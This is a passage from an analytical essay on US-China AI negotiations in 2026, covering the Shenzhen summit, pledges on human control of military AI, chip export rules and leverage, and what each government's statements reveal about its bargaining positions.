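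Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reproduces the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks. Trump mentioned "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account has only a general line about human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which the Chinese account doesn't mention.

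If Bessent's description is accurate, the new pledge extends the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to military decisions generally. It is still vague, since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision, and the other side cannot check even that. The pledge also places no limit on how capable either country's AI may become, which helps explain why neither had to make a concession to get it.

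It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November was held separately from the leaders' meeting. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any results from it. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same gathering in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The two countries were still in dispute over chips. A new American rule took effect on the day the leaders met. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which let them use the chips without importing them. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the meeting took place amid new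 friction over American chip restrictions.

The rule worsens China's fallback, and it could also make licensed chips more attractive, because a laboratory that can no longer rent chips abroad has more reason to want them at home. If the H200s' value to Chinese AI companies rose from 3 to 5 in the earlier example, the Chinese government would gain 1 by letting them in, and the United States could then offer the chips as a side payment. The rule might also have the opposite effect, by convincing Beijing that it cannot rely on American chips in any form. Washington has not publicly offered to relax the rule in return for restraint, so for now the rule hurts China whether or not it cooperates.

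### Whether to use chips as leverage

American experts disagree about whether chips belong in AI talks. In 2024, Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described a group of officials and analysts who wanted to use chip exports as a bargaining tool, though with countries such as Saudi Arabia in mind. Goldstein and Salib would put similar pressure on China by holding back its AI progress until it agreed to a joint slowdown. The United States has sold chip licences for revenue and suspended a blacklist rule as part of a trade deal, but it has never openly offered either in return for limits on AI.

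MacCarthy and Schonander argue in a Brookings article that chip controls should stay out of safety talks. Separating the two subjects clearly helps with measures that both sides want anyway. Suppose a hotline is worth 0.3 to each government, but China will agree to it only if the United States relaxes chip controls, which the United States counts as a loss of 1. The United States refuses, and both governments lose a hotline that they would have agreed to in separate talks.

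The same separation would make a larger agreement harder. A country that loses 1 by accepting restraint needs something in return, and chips are among the few things the United States has that China badly wants. The governments could set up the hotline now without mentioning chips, and bring chips in once they discuss limits that burden one side more than the other. But until then, the United States would have to avoid giving away or selling the relevant concessions.

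In May 2026, Anthropic held that the United States should secure its lead first and use it to obtain better terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he wanted to keep the restrictions on chip sales to China but said that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody's interest. Under the proposal, China would have accepted a slower pace and a continuing disadvantage in chips, and it's hard to see what it would have received in exchange apart from safety.

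Bessent offered some support for securing the lead first. In May he told CNBC that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But the United States was also ahead in 2025, when there were no talks, so something else must have changed. One candidate is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials in both countries after its release in April 2026. That can't be the whole explanation either, because a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already called in January for official talks to resume.

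Chinese experts tend to ask for access and equal standing. aisafetychina summarises several of their articles from around the time of the Beijing summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted reciprocal exchanges on incident reports and methods for testing models, and said China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also wanted poorer countries to have a place in AI governance. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. The September summit produced such a channel.

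These experts do not speak for their government, but Beijing has made similar points through its diplomacy. Roytburg reports that in July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 member countries include none of the large Western democracies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

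Equal standing would be a smaller concession for the United States than chips. Washington could, for example, let China help write the tests for dangerous models without shipping it any hardware. Beijing might value this highly, just as recognition as a great power helped Japan's leaders accept a smaller navy in the 1920s. But equality in the talks might not make up for a permanent compute ratio of 9 to 1, which is far more lopsided than the naval ratio Japan eventually rejected.

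### What public statements reveal about reservation values

Each government has reasons to hide its reservation value. In May 2024 an American official said the export controls on chips were not negotiable. Nineteen months later a different administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than those the controls had first blocked. The official may have been sincere, but the statement was not a reliable indication of what the United States would later accept.

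Actions are better evidence, though they are also ambiguous. The United States licensed H200s for a quarter of the revenue, which may show that it would accept a smaller lead in compute for a fairly modest sum. But its officials may instead have expected China to block the chips, or hoped that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China's refusal shows that it did not want those chips on those terms in 2025 and 2026, but it might still accept newer chips, or H200s if it had no other source.

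Agreeing to talk reveals even less, because a government can benefit from talks without intending to make a deal. One American official said before Geneva that being seen to engage seriously with China would help the United States win over other countries. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended the new dialogue as a way to see where China was going with AI and to understand its vulnerabilities. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as asking how else the United States could learn to exploit them, a remark that gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to reveal less.

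The agreements the two governments did reach are weak evidence too, since they chose easy subjects. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, said that both sides might prefer to start with something like farm trade, where they can show results. Trump also had a domestic reason to want farm sales after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Agreement on soybeans and hotlines shows that both governments can accept deals that require small concessions, but it is almost no evidence that they would accept deals that require large ones.

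The record from 2024 to 2026 is therefore compatible with very different reservation values. China might accept a fixed compute ratio for a payment worth 0.5, or only for one worth at least 5. In either case, it could have joined the incident channel, blocked the H200s and asked for looser controls, as it did. The record is also compatible with very different US reservation values for restraint.

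A specific, conditional offer would reveal more about the least China would accept. The United States could, for example, offer Chinese laboratories a set amount of rented computing power in return for inspections of their largest data centres. If Beijing refused, it would probably want more than that, and a counteroffer would give Washington some idea of how much more. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
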